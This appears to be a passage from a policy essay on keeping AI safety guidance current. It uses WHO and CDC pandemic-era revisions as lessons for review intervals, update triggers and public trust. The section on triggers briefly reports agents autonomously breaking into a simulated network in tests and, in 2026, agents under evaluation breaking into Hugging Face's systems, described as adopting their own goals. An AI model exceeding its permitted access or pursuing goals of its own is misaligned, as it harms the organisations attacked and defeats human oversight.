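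| Date | Patients | WHO's advice | Main new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2020 | In hospital, at any severity | Conditional, against | Solidarity, early results: 301 of 2,743 died with the drug and 303 of 2,708 without |
| 22 April 2022 | Mildly or moderately ill, at highest risk of needing hospital | Conditional, for | PINETREE trial: 2 of 279 went into hospital with the drug and 15 of 283 without |
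| 16 September 2022 | Severely ill | Conditional, for | Solidarity, final results: of patients on oxygen but not a ventilator, 14.6% died with the drug and 16.3% without |
| 16 September 2022 | Critically ill | Conditional, against | Solidarity, final results: of patients already on a ventilator, 151 of 359 died with the drug and 134 of 347 without |

For the first version, the panel pooled data from four trials covering 7,333 patients. It stressed that the evidence did not prove the drug useless, and it supported further trials. The drug was expensive and required a drip, so the panel wanted proof of a benefit before hospitals spent money on it.

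The April 2022 advice concerned people whom the earlier trials had hardly studied. In the PINETREE trial, patients who were ill at home received the drug for three days, and 0.7% of them were hospitalised, compared with 5.3% of those who did not receive it. The result changed WHO's advice but did not contradict its earlier findings about hospital patients.

The September advice for severely ill patients reversed the 2020 advice. Yet Solidarity's overall result had barely changed. In the early results, the death rate with the drug was 0.95 times the rate without it. In the final results, from 8,275 patients, it was 0.91 times, still compatible with no effect. With more patients, the panel could separate the severely ill, who seemed to benefit, from those already on ventilators, who did not. Splitting patients into groups can mislead, because one group will often look better by luck. Here the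 difference had a plausible explanation, since an antiviral should help most before the disease has done its worst damage. The panel also kept the advice conditional.

WHO did not always update its living guidance quickly. It issued the first version five weeks after Solidarity's early results appeared, but each later change came at least four months after the trial report it was based on.

In the same September version, WHO strongly advised against two antibody drugs that it had previously suggested for some patients. The advice changed because the virus had changed, not because the old trials were wrong. Laboratory tests indicated that the antibodies were unlikely to work against the omicron variant. Advice on AI agents will often go out of date in the same way, as the agents change.

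### The arithmetic of a review interval

An agency can estimate how much of its advice will be stale by the time it looks again. Suppose, for illustration, that half of its recommendations go out of date in six months, at a constant rate. The share that is out of date t months after a review is then

1 − (1/2)^(t/6)

This share is 29% after three months and 75% after twelve. A reader who arrives at a random moment between reviews will encounter a lower share, because it starts at zero after each review.

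| Time between reviews | Stale just before the next review | Stale on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11% | 6% |
| 3 months | 29% | 15% |
| 6 months | 50% | 28% |
| 12 months | 75% | 46% |

To keep the share of stale advice below 10% at all times, the agency would have to review all of its advice about every four weeks. If each review takes a month to write up, as at NICE, then by the time a new version appears, advice reviewed every three months is up to four months behind the evidence and 37% of it is stale.

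Few agencies could keep to a four-week schedule, and they don't need to, because recommendations go out of date at different rates. If advice about passwords has a half-life of five years, only 13% of it will be out of date after a year. An agency that reviews such advice annually can use the time saved for barriers.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption. It fits NICE's drug advice fairly well. Given the median of 335 days, it implies that a quarter of the advice would change within 139 days and three-quarters within 670, while the actual figures were 161 and 775. It doesn't fit advice that a single event can make outdated. If a new model defeats every barrier of a certain kind, all the advice about those barriers becomes outdated on the same day. No fixed review interval would help much in that case, which is a reason to set review triggers as well as review dates.

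### Updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report

The best-known attempt to keep an AI document current is the *International AI Safety Report*, which is a scientific report rather than guidance. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, and its writers intended to publish annually. In the first "key update", *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that the field was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes sometimes occurred within weeks. That update came out on 15 October 2025 and covered only capabilities and their implications for certain risks. The second update, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. The next full edition was ready in February 2026.

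A short update on one subject is quicker to write than a new edition, and it spares readers the parts that haven't changed. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *Transformer*, gives another reason for short updates. People soon treat startling new capabilities as normal, so they find it hard to judge how fast AI is changing unless somebody compares those capabilities with earlier ones.

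Even with its key updates, the report is not a living document. Readers had no published trigger for when to expect an update, and they waited nearly nine months for the first and another six weeks for the second. The updates were also separate from the January text, which did not change, so anyone who read only the January edition would have missed them.

The February edition handled changes better. It opens with a page on developments since the previous edition, and Bengio and colleagues state that they narrowed its scope, so it no longer covers topics such as privacy, bias and copyright. Without that note, a reader might have assumed that the writers no longer thought those risks important.

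### Which triggers suit AI

The February edition also became dated quickly. It concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks by themselves, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*). The network had no active defenders, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, an agency whose advice assumed that long attacks need human help would have had to reconsider that advice within ten months.

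A capability trigger has to name the test and the score. The October 2025 update reported that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. Four months later, the February edition reported a rise from under 10 minutes to about half an hour for tasks AI could complete reliably. A trigger worded as "when agents can do a two-hour task" would have gone off by the first measure but not the second.

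Setting the score also requires some statistics. In the invented barrier tests, an agent got through in 3 of 200 runs. Suppose the agency decides to reconvene its panel if a newer agent gets through in five or more of 200. If the true rate is still 1.5%, chance alone will trigger a meeting in about 18% of tests. A threshold of eight would cut false alarms to about 1%, but it would detect a doubling of the true rate only a quarter of the time, compared with 72% for a threshold of five. Since a false alarm leads only to an extra panel meeting, the lower threshold is better.

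Incident triggers are harder to word. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A United Nations panel of 40 experts had just published its preliminary report on AI on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel responded to the break-in with a separate brief on 21 September, issued as an "advance unedited version". The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two lessons from the incident, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

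Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had taken up this incident before others, and objected that it had treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. The panel may have had good reasons for its choice, but a trigger published beforehand would have answered that question. It wouldn't have settled the objection, because people can agree that an incident is serious and still disagree about its cause. An agency can partly avoid that dispute by tying the trigger to a specific recommendation. For the barrier advice, it only needs to know whether an agent got through a barrier of that kind, regardless of the agent's goals.

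The release of a comparable open-weight model is a reason to update guidance, and it has no close equivalent in medicine. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run or modify it without the developer's oversight. Advice that relies on a developer to block misuse or cut off a customer stops working once attackers can download an equally capable model.

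In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used general benchmark scores to calculate a lag of about three months for the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December. These estimates can all be right, since a model may catch up in general ability before it does in cyber-attacks. An agency should use the estimate for the ability its advice depends on.

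An agency can estimate when this trigger will occur and start revising its advice beforehand. GPT-6 Astra was available for testing by late September 2026, so if the cyber lag holds, an open-weight model of similar skill might appear around April 2027. The triggers below are invented examples that would suit the barrier guidance.

| Trigger | Advice to reconsider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent gets through the barrier in five or more of 200 runs of our standard test | Barriers | Agents may behave differently when tested |
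| An organisation confirms that an agent got through such a barrier and did damage | Barriers and means of halting | Victims may not notice or report it |
| An open-weight model matches, on our cyber test, the best closed model available when we wrote the advice | Anything that relies on a developer's safeguards | Attackers have the model as soon as the agency does |

### Does constant revision wear readers out?

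A firm that follows 40 recommendations with a half-life of six months would face about 55 changes a year, more than one a week. Its engineers would soon stop reading the notices. Cheyne and colleagues similarly note that hospitals have to rewrite their own procedures whenever a guideline changes, so updates are of little use if they come faster than staff can respond.

An agency can search for evidence more often than it publishes. It might search every week, publish urgent changes at once and hold the rest for a quarterly version. Judging by the stroke guidelines, most searches would lead to no change. The agency can record wording corrections in the log without emailing every reader. Of the 954 changes in the NICE study, 163 were minor edits of this kind, which staff could make without reviewing the evidence again.

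The agency can also write advice that needs fewer changes. Ten recommendations with a half-life of five years would need between one and two changes a year. Advice to "be able to cut the agent's network access immediately" will probably outlast advice to buy a particular product, though the more general advice helps an inexperienced engineer less.

Early compliers have a more serious complaint. A firm that buys a barrier in January and learns in April that it didn't need one has wasted money, while a competitor that ignored the advice has lost nothing. If this happens repeatedly, firms will wait for version 2.0. The model for timing advice shows when the complaint is justified. Suppose the firms themselves would have suffered the averted harm, and they had to spend the extra 5 on equipment. In the model's first case, three months of compliance brings an expected gain of 6 and an expected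 waste of 3.5, so early compliers still gain on average. When compliance costs 2.5 a month, the expected gain is only 1.5, and they lose on average.

An agency can't refund what firms spent following its earlier advice, but it can avoid adding to the loss. It can warn firms against signing long contracts before the review-by date. When it changes the advice, it can tell auditors to accept the previous version for, say, another six months, unless the old measure has turned out to be dangerous. In that case, the agency has to ask the firms that acted first to pay again, and it should explain why.

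## Public health advice that was later revised

Health agencies repeatedly had to change their advice during the COVID-19 pandemic and explain the changes. *Evolution of WHO COVID-19 mask guidelines amid intense demands for rapid advice* (Ford, Hamilton Hurwitz and colleagues, 2024) counts 21 updates to WHO's mask guidance alone between January 2020 and October 2023. Advice can change for at least five reasons, and a better process would prevent only some of these changes.

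| Reason | Meaning | Case | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated motive | The issuer had a reason that it hid or played down | US advice against masks for the public | March to 3 April 2020 |
| Changed circumstances | The advice fitted the facts until the facts changed | US advice on masks for vaccinated people | 13 May to 27 July 2021 |
| Misreading | The evidence available at the time did not support the advice | WHO on airborne spread | 28 March 2020 to 30 April 2021 |
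| Publishing error | The issuer put out the wrong text | A US web page on aerosols | 18 to 21 September 2020 |
| New evidence | Researchers learned something that nobody had known | US authorisation of hydroxychloroquine | 28 March to 15 June 2020 |

An issuer that misread the early studies often waits for a new study and then credits it for the revised advice, so a misreading is easy to mistake for a change in the evidence. Reviewers can tell the two apart by asking whether a careful reader could have reached the revised advice from the evidence available when the original advice was issued.

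Hindsight makes that question hard to answer fairly. In the first case of the timing model, the agency was right to issue its advice at p = 0.3, although it would have to reverse that advice seven times in ten. So a reversal doesn't prove the original decision was bad. People also remember the critics who turned out to be right and forget the others.

### Masks and the supply for hospitals

Around the start of March 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that masks would not protect them and that health workers needed the masks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also advised against masks for anyone who wasn't sick or caring for someone sick. On 28 March, the CDC denied that it had scheduled an update. Six days later, it recommended fabric masks in public places where people could not easily keep their distance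 (Laestadius, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public*).

CDC explained the change in its mask advice by citing new studies in which infected people without symptoms had passed on the virus. Concern about supply had also influenced the earlier advice. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told the news site TheStreet that health officials had worried that hospital staff would run short of masks.

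Adams had mentioned this motive in the same tweet, so calling it "unstated" is only partly fair. But the public couldn't see how much of the advice depended on it. Making fabric masks at home doesn't reduce a hospital's supply, so a shortage of surgical masks was no reason to discourage it. The day after the CDC changed its advice, Adams posted a video showing how to make a mask from a T-shirt.

Agencies elsewhere disagreed, although they had access to much the same studies. Laestadius and colleagues checked official websites in 25 countries and regions in late March 2020. Sixteen advised the general public against masks, and nine recommended them in public or poorly ventilated places. Apart from Austria, every place that recommended them was in Asia or the Middle East, where more people had worn masks in earlier outbreaks. Iran's health agency did both because it had posted new advice without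 taking down the old page. *Public Responses to Policy Reversals* (Sheluchin, Johnston and van der Linden, 2020) describes Canada's move from discouraging masks to requiring them.

WHO changed its position more slowly and explained itself better. On 6 April it wrote that it had no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the wider community. Its *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020), dated 5 June, advised governments to encourage masks in places such as shops and buses in areas where the virus was spreading, though it still reported no direct evidence that this would work.

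The new information was mostly about how the virus spread. One review had estimated that 16% of infected people never developed symptoms, and in a Chinese study 9 of 63 such people had infected someone else. WHO warned that these studies were small and open to error. It also cited people's preferences and the difficulty of keeping a distance in many places. WHO opened the document with a list of changes from the April version, set out possible harms, and asked the public to leave scarce medical masks to health workers and people at high risk. It presented the advice as conditional and the evidence as weak.

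US officials could have done the same in March 2020 without a new study. They might have written: "We don't know whether masks protect healthy people in public. Hospitals are short of medical masks, so please leave those to them. A fabric mask may help a little." This candour might have led to more panic buying, though we can't test that. But Adams had already told people that hospitals needed masks, which implied that masks were valuable, so the actual message carried the same risk.

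### What trials of masks have found

The effect of better advice in March on infections depends on how well masks work, which experts still dispute. Researchers have since run randomised trials in Denmark (Bundgaard and colleagues), Bangladesh (Abaluck and colleagues) and Norway (Solberg and colleagues). Another, by Loeb and colleagues, compared medical masks with respirators, which fit tightly and filter finer particles, among hospital staff in four countries.

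| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 4,862 people who finished | Advice to wear a surgical mask outside the home, or no such advice | 1.8% caught COVID-19 with the advice, 2.1% without |
| Bangladesh, about 342,000 adults in 600 villages | Free masks and promotion, or neither | 0.68% had confirmed infection with symptoms, against 0.76% |
| Norway, 4,647 adults | Surgical mask in public for two weeks, or none | 8.9% reported a respiratory infection, against 12.2% |
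| Hospitals, 1,009 staff | Medical masks or respirators | 10.5% caught COVID-19 with masks, 9.3% with respirators |

The Danish result is consistent with anything from 46% fewer infections to 23% more. In Norway, participants reported their own symptoms and knew whether they had been wearing a mask, which could have influenced their answers. In Bangladesh, the promotion raised proper mask use from about 13% to 42% and cut symptomatic infections by about 9.5%. If the effect grew in proportion to mask use, universal use would cut them by about a third, but nobody tested that, and the margin of error for the 9.5% extends to zero.

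A January 2023 Cochrane review concluded that wearing masks in the community probably makes little or no difference to flu-like or COVID-like illness. Many people took this to mean that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, objected that the review had examined whether promoting masks slowed the spread of infection, and that the results were inconclusive.

Researchers disagree about masks partly because they are asking different questions. Those who rely on laboratory tests and observational studies mostly want to know what a mask does for someone who wears it properly, while the trials mostly measured the effect of telling people to wear one. That effect is more relevant to an agency deciding whether to issue advice, because advice is all it can supply. So far, the evidence appears to show a modest benefit at best, with considerable uncertainty.

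### Masks for vaccinated people

On 13 May 2021 the CDC told fully vaccinated Americans they could stop wearing masks in most places, including indoors. On 27 July it advised them to wear masks again in indoor public places wherever transmission was substantial or high.

In between, the Delta variant had become dominant. Good evidence supported the May advice, including a study of 3,950 health and other frontline workers in which vaccines prevented about 90% of infections. But the workers had mostly been exposed to earlier variants. WHO had classified the lineage that includes Delta as a variant of concern on 10 May, three days before CDC relaxed its advice.

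CDC called its recommendations interim, and its director, Rochelle Walensky, warned on 13 May that the agency might have to change them if things got worse, but she didn't say what would count as worse. CDC could have named a trigger for an update, such as a new variant reaching a fifth of cases. Delta accounted for about half of US cases by early July, so such a trigger might have led CDC to recommend masks again a few weeks sooner. It couldn't have prevented the revision, because the virus had changed.

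CDC published the main evidence for the July change three days after making the change, and outside scientists could not check the evidence until then. In an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, 346 of 469 infected people were fully vaccinated. That proportion proves little, since most people in the state had been vaccinated too. More worryingly, samples from vaccinated and unvaccinated patients contained similar amounts of virus, which suggested that both groups might pass it on.

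In August 2022, CDC announced the results of an internal review based on about 120 interviews. The review concluded that the agency should release its findings and data faster and turn them into guidance that people could easily understand. CDC director Rochelle Walensky said publicly that the agency had made "some pretty dramatic, pretty public mistakes".

### Whether the virus was airborne

WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the community, during home care* (2020), dated 19 March, described COVID-19 as spreading "either via respiratory droplets or contact". WHO promised to revise the guidance as more data became available, but this promise covered the whole document, so readers could not tell that the statement about transmission was among its weakest parts. On 28 March, WHO posted on social media, as a "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne.

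WHO relied on a long-standing division by size. Infection-control specialists treated particles wider than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or so, and smaller ones as aerosols, which float. Physics gives no support for a boundary there. A small sphere falls through still air at a steady speed of

v = ρgd² / 18η

where ρ is the density of the liquid, g is the acceleration due to gravity, d is the diameter of the sphere and η is the viscosity of air. From a height of 1.5 metres, a watery particle 5 micrometres wide takes about 33 minutes to land, and one 20 micrometres wide takes about two minutes. In air drifting at 10 centimetres a second, the larger particle, supposedly a droplet, would travel about 12 metres. Many particles also shrink as they dry, which keeps them up for longer.

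In a scientific brief of 29 March, WHO noted that an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases had recorded no airborne transmission. But contact tracers look mainly among people who were close to a patient, and at close range they can't tell droplet infection from aerosol infection.

SARS is caused by a virus closely related to the one that causes COVID-19. In 2004, Yu and colleagues attributed a large SARS outbreak at Amoy Gardens, a Hong Kong housing complex, to airborne spread. According to Ford and colleagues, WHO's first COVID-19 guidelines with advice on masks drew on guidance for SARS and for MERS, another coronavirus disease. WHO could therefore have taken the indirect evidence it was already using as a sign that COVID-19 might also be airborne.

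By June 2020 WHO described airborne spread outside certain medical procedures as an area of active research. It wanted proof that virus in the air could still infect people and called for high-quality research, including randomised trials. It had not held the droplet theory to the same standard, which is the best reason to call the case a misreading rather than bad luck.

WHO took 13 months to correct its advice on airborne spread of the virus. On 6 July 2020 an academic journal published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health bodies to recognise airborne spread. Three days later WHO accepted that it could not rule out aerosol transmission in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. On 30 April 2021 it said on its website that people could catch the virus by inhaling it, and that it could travel further than conversational distance indoors.

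Ford and colleagues, several of whom work at WHO, give a more sympathetic account. They point out that scientists in different fields used "airborne" to mean different things, and that WHO's advice had included ventilation since January 2020. A consultation that WHO began in November 2021 settled on the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of every size. The terms did cause confusion, but the disagreement also had practical consequences. In June 2020 most members of WHO's panel voted to keep medical masks as the standard for staff treating COVID-19 patients and to recommend respirators only for procedures that generate aerosols. They allowed wider use where respirators were plentiful, and listed supply and cost among their considerations.

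#### The British inquiry

The UK made a similar error. *We coped, but only just* (2026), a statement the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published with its report on health care, concluded that the initial infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and failed to consider how far it also spread by aerosol. The Hazards Campaign (2026), which wants the government to replace such guidance with law, says the mistake lasted more than fifteen months.

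In a closing statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the UK Health Security Agency argued that the UK didn't have to follow WHO, but that WHO's guidance was informative because it drew on the available evidence. That is a reasonable defence of the guidance in March 2020, when British officials had little time and most major health bodies held the same view.

The BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* quotes minutes from a 22 December 2020 meeting of the group that wrote the UK's guidance. Colin Brown of Public Health England told colleagues that the understanding of aerosol transmission had changed, and that they should advise respirators in all health care settings while they waited for evidence. The group decided not to upgrade its guidance. The proposal came from inside the public health system, nine months into the pandemic, so the group's decision can't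 be excused as ignorance of the alternative.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations*, its chair, Heather Hallett, calls for a body that includes experts in viral transmission to draft guidance. The body would have to allow for every plausible route of transmission until there was enough evidence to rule one out, and explain its precautions. WHO added specialists in ventilation and airborne particles to its process in August 2020, five months after its "FACT" statement. According to NHS Providers' (2024) summary, the Inquiry's first report found a related problem in the UK's planning before the pandemic, when advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and were prone to groupthink.

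A better panel would probably have changed the guidance in 2020, but it could not have increased the supply of respirators. The Inquiry found that protective equipment was especially scarce at the start and that staff sometimes worked in unsuitable kit. How much respirators would have helped is still disputed. CATA (2026), an alliance of health professionals that campaigned on airborne spread, welcomes the Inquiry's findings but rejects the UK Health Security Agency's position that respirators are no more effective than surgical masks. The hospital trial does not resolve this, because its result is compatible with masks being somewhat better or much worse than respirators. The surest gain from accepting airborne spread earlier would have been stronger advice to open windows and improve ventilation, which didn't depend on scarce equipment.

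### A page posted in error

On 18 September 2020 CDC changed a web page to say that the virus commonly spread through small airborne particles, which could travel further than six feet. On 21 September it removed the text and said that staff had posted a draft in error. A senior official, Jay Butler, told the *Washington Post* that the draft had gone up without technical review. On 5 October CDC published a more cautious version, accepting that the virus could "sometimes" spread through the air.

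CDC withdrew the text for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Its knowledge of aerosols had not changed between Friday and Monday, and the text it removed was closer to the later consensus than the one it restored. But readers who saw only that the agency had acknowledged airborne spread and then retracted the statement could easily have concluded that the science had been wrong. The Conversation's *Why mixed messaging can erode trust in institutions* used the episode as an example of conflicting messages that leave people unsure whom to believe.

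Of the five cases, this is the one better procedure would most clearly have prevented. An unreviewed draft is less likely to be published if a second person has to approve each change before it goes live. If one is published anyway, the agency can explain in a dated log entry that it withdrew the text because nobody had reviewed it, that its scientists are still considering the claim, and when they expect to decide. CDC's short notice included the first two points but no date for a decision.

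### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an emergency authorisation for two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine. It let doctors give stockpiled supplies to hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The authorisation was legal permission rather than advice, but it is included here because it was provisional and many people took it as an endorsement.

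The law required the FDA only to find it reasonable to believe that the drugs might be effective, and that their known and potential benefits outweighed the risks. The evidence consisted of laboratory experiments and a few reports on small numbers of patients. In the most famous report, a French team had given hydroxychloroquine to 26 patients but left six of them out of the analysis, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. Of the other 20, 14 tested negative for the virus on the sixth day, compared with 2 of 16 untreated patients. The patients had not been randomly assigned to receive the drug. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

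The FDA was fairly open about these limits. It told doctors that nobody knew the best dose or length of treatment, and it encouraged trials. On 24 April it warned that the drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms and advised against using them outside hospitals or trials.

Good evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial. On 5 June its investigators announced that 25.7% of 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of 3,132 given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result made a worthwhile benefit unlikely. The FDA revoked its authorisation of the drug on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. It also cited evidence that the suggested doses were unlikely to stop the virus.

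The FDA corrected itself quickly once the trial results came out, but a better process might have produced the answer sooner. On 1 April the UK's chief medical officers urged doctors to enrol patients in trials instead of prescribing unproven drugs outside them, and RECOVERY produced its result about two months later. The American authorisation excluded patients who could join a trial, but that helped only at hospitals that offered one. If the US government had set up a simple national trial at the same time, many of the American prescriptions could have produced evidence.

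The case may also involve an unstated motive, so it may belong in more than one row of the table. President Trump publicly promoted the drug a week before the authorisation. Rick Bright, who led the agency that requested the authorisation, later alleged in a whistleblower complaint that officials had pressed for wide access for political reasons.

New evidence can also be false. On 25 May 2020, WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its Solidarity trial after *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 patients that linked the drug to more deaths. WHO resumed that part of the trial on 3 June. A day later, three of the study's four authors retracted the paper because the company that supplied the data would not let independent reviewers examine them. The nine-day pause was a sensible response to a possible danger because it was easy to undo. An AI agency that receives an alarming test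 result from a private company could likewise issue a temporary warning while it asks for the underlying records.

### Surface cleaning, where correction came late

People notice when advice is reversed, but advice that stays in place too long can do more harm and still go unnoticed.

In March 2020 health agencies had good reason to recommend disinfecting surfaces. Other respiratory viruses can spread through contaminated surfaces, and van Doremalen and colleagues had just found in laboratory experiments that the virus could survive on plastic for 72 hours. It also survived in the air for the full three hours they tested. Agencies acted much more readily on the finding about surfaces than on the one about air.

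In May 2020 CDC clarified that touching contaminated surfaces was not thought to be the main way the virus spread. In July the microbiologist Emanuel Goldman argued in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that researchers had used far more virus in laboratory tests than a cough would leave on a door handle. But CDC did not publish a full reassessment until 5 April 2021, when it estimated that the risk of infection from touching a contaminated surface was generally below 1 in 10,000. It advised that ordinary cleaning was enough in most places unless someone infected had been there within the past day.

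New York closed its subway every night from May 2020 to May 2021 to disinfect the trains. *Nature* reported in January 2021 that the city's transit authority expected to spend close to $380 million a year on COVID-related cleaning. The authority had asked federal officials whether it could concentrate on aerosols, and they had told it to keep working on surfaces as well.

CDC came closer to withdrawing its advice than reversing it, because cleaning a table does little harm. The change may have taken so long because unnecessary cleaning rarely hurts anyone enough to make them complain, while an official who drops a precaution too early can expect blame. Evidence that panels could use was also slow to arrive. *From evidence to policy* (Hamilton Hurwitz, Dunn and colleagues) lists whether hospitals needed extra cleaning for this virus among the questions that WHO eventually put to systematic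 reviewers.

This case shows a weakness in the British Inquiry's recommendation. Surfaces were a plausible route of infection in March 2020, and an agency required to guard against every plausible route until the evidence ruled it out would have kept the cleaning advice too. It might have kept it even longer, since nobody can prove that a surface never infects anyone. The rule works better if the issuer also decides in advance how small a risk must be for it to drop a measure, and sets a review-by date. With a date in September 2020, CDC would have had to defend or drop its disinfection advice about seven months before it published its reassessment.

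## What revisions and early errors cost in trust

Each of these corrections gave people some reason to think less of the agency that made it. In the spring of 2020, economists and psychologists began to measure how far people's opinions fell. They used "trust" to mean several things, and an agency can lose one of them while keeping the others.

### Trust, trustworthiness and compliance

A reader trusts an agency if they rely on its advice without checking it for themselves. The agency is trustworthy if it is competent and honest enough to make that reliance sensible. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Compliance means following the advice, for whatever reason.

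People can comply without being persuaded. On 1 July 2020 President Trump, who had said he would not wear a mask, said in a television interview that masks were a good idea. *When Political Pivots Shift Behaviors but Not Beliefs* (Konechni, 2026) studied a panel of Americans who answered the same questions about every two weeks. *Trump's 2020 pivot on face masks changed Republican behavior* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chance of a Republican saying they wore a mask rose by five percentage points in the days after the interview. That closed about 40% of the gap with Democrats, but Republicans' beliefs about whether masks worked did not change.

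People can also trust an agency without following its advice. Lohmann and Albarracín (2022) followed 2,549 American adults through the 2018–19 flu season. Trust in the CDC made people more likely to get vaccinated, but only if their circumstances made it easier, such as having insurance that covered the vaccine. Similarly, an engineer may trust the NCSC but have no budget for what it recommends, and a competitor who has never heard of the NCSC may do what it recommends because an insurer requires it.

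People may trust a careful new institute very little and keep trusting a famous agency for years after its work has declined, so a fall in trust isn't always harmful. Some Americans trusted officials less once they learned how much worries about hospital supplies had shaped the early advice against masks. They had learned something true about how those officials worked. An agency should want as much trust as it deserves and no more, because readers who trust it too much will follow its weakest advice as firmly as its best.

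In most of the experiments, participants rate how trustworthy or expert an agency seems, usually from 1 to 7. These ratings don't directly measure any of the three things, and they are only a rough guide to whether participants would rely on the agency.

### Reminding people that advice has changed

In October 2020, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues had 300 people in Canada and the US read four short passages about COVID-19 (*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, 2021). One group read versions that stressed how much the findings and guidance had changed, while the other read similar passages that stressed how steady they had been.

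The people who read about change rated health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower and their trustworthiness 0.31 points lower, though the difference in trustworthiness just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Canadians who read about change rated their willingness to download the contact-tracing app at 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for those who read about steadiness. Americans' willingness hardly differed. Intentions to get vaccinated didn't differ significantly either, perhaps because more than 80% of participants already expected to accept a vaccine. Since nobody read a neutral version, reading about change may have lowered ratings, reading about steadiness may have raised them, or both.

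Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, in *When guidance changes*, describe an earlier, larger experiment with 1,900 Americans in early April 2020. Participants had a financial incentive to answer carefully, and all saw the CDC's latest projection of deaths. Some, chosen at random, also read how President Trump had earlier played down the threat. These participants were less likely to revise their own estimates in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government. As Gretton and colleagues note, they may have reacted to the original downplaying rather than to the change. Either way, the president's record reduced the influence of the CDC's projection, which should worry any AI safety body inside a government.

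Rafkin and colleagues say their results fit a model in which people treat official statements as noisy signals of the truth. In the simplest version of such a model, a reader who sees an official figure moves part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (official figure − old estimate)

w = U² / (U² + E²)

Here U is how unsure the reader is of their own estimate, and E is the size of the error they expect in official figures. Suppose a firm guesses that 2 in every 100 agents will do damage this year, and an agency puts the figure at 10. If U and E are equal, w is 1/2 and the firm moves to 6. If past mistakes lead the firm to expect official errors twice as large, w is 1/5 and it moves only to 3.6, even if the agency is right this time.

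On this model, the reason for a revision should matter a great deal. When the CDC asked vaccinated people to wear masks again, the virus had changed, so the revision was weak evidence that the agency makes large errors. WHO's misreading of airborne spread was much stronger evidence that it makes such errors. Readers who can't tell these kinds of revision apart will probably raise E both times, so an agency has a selfish reason to explain exactly why it is changing its advice. An agency also loses less trust from a mistake if it admitted from the start that its figure might be far off, because readers had already set E high, but those readers also give its first figure less weight.

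### Forewarning

Forewarning means that an agency, when it issues advice, tells people it expects the advice to change and why. Gretton and colleagues tested something close to this in their second study, on 1,399 Americans in November and December 2020. Some participants first read a 98-word message explaining that better evidence replaces earlier evidence and asking them to imagine being a health authority that has to keep up. Everyone then read passages stressing either change or steadiness, as before.

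| Average answer | Steady, no forewarning | Changed, no forewarning | Steady, forewarned | Changed, forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities' expertise (1–7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Authorities' trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get a vaccine (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Among people who had not read the message, reading about change lowered both ratings of the authorities by a little under 0.4 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect (d = 0.25). In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had read about change would give the lower rating roughly 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Among people who had read the message, the gap disappeared.

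However, when the passages stressed steadiness, participants who had been told to expect change, but then read about none, rated the authorities' expertise lower than the others did and reported taking precautions less often.

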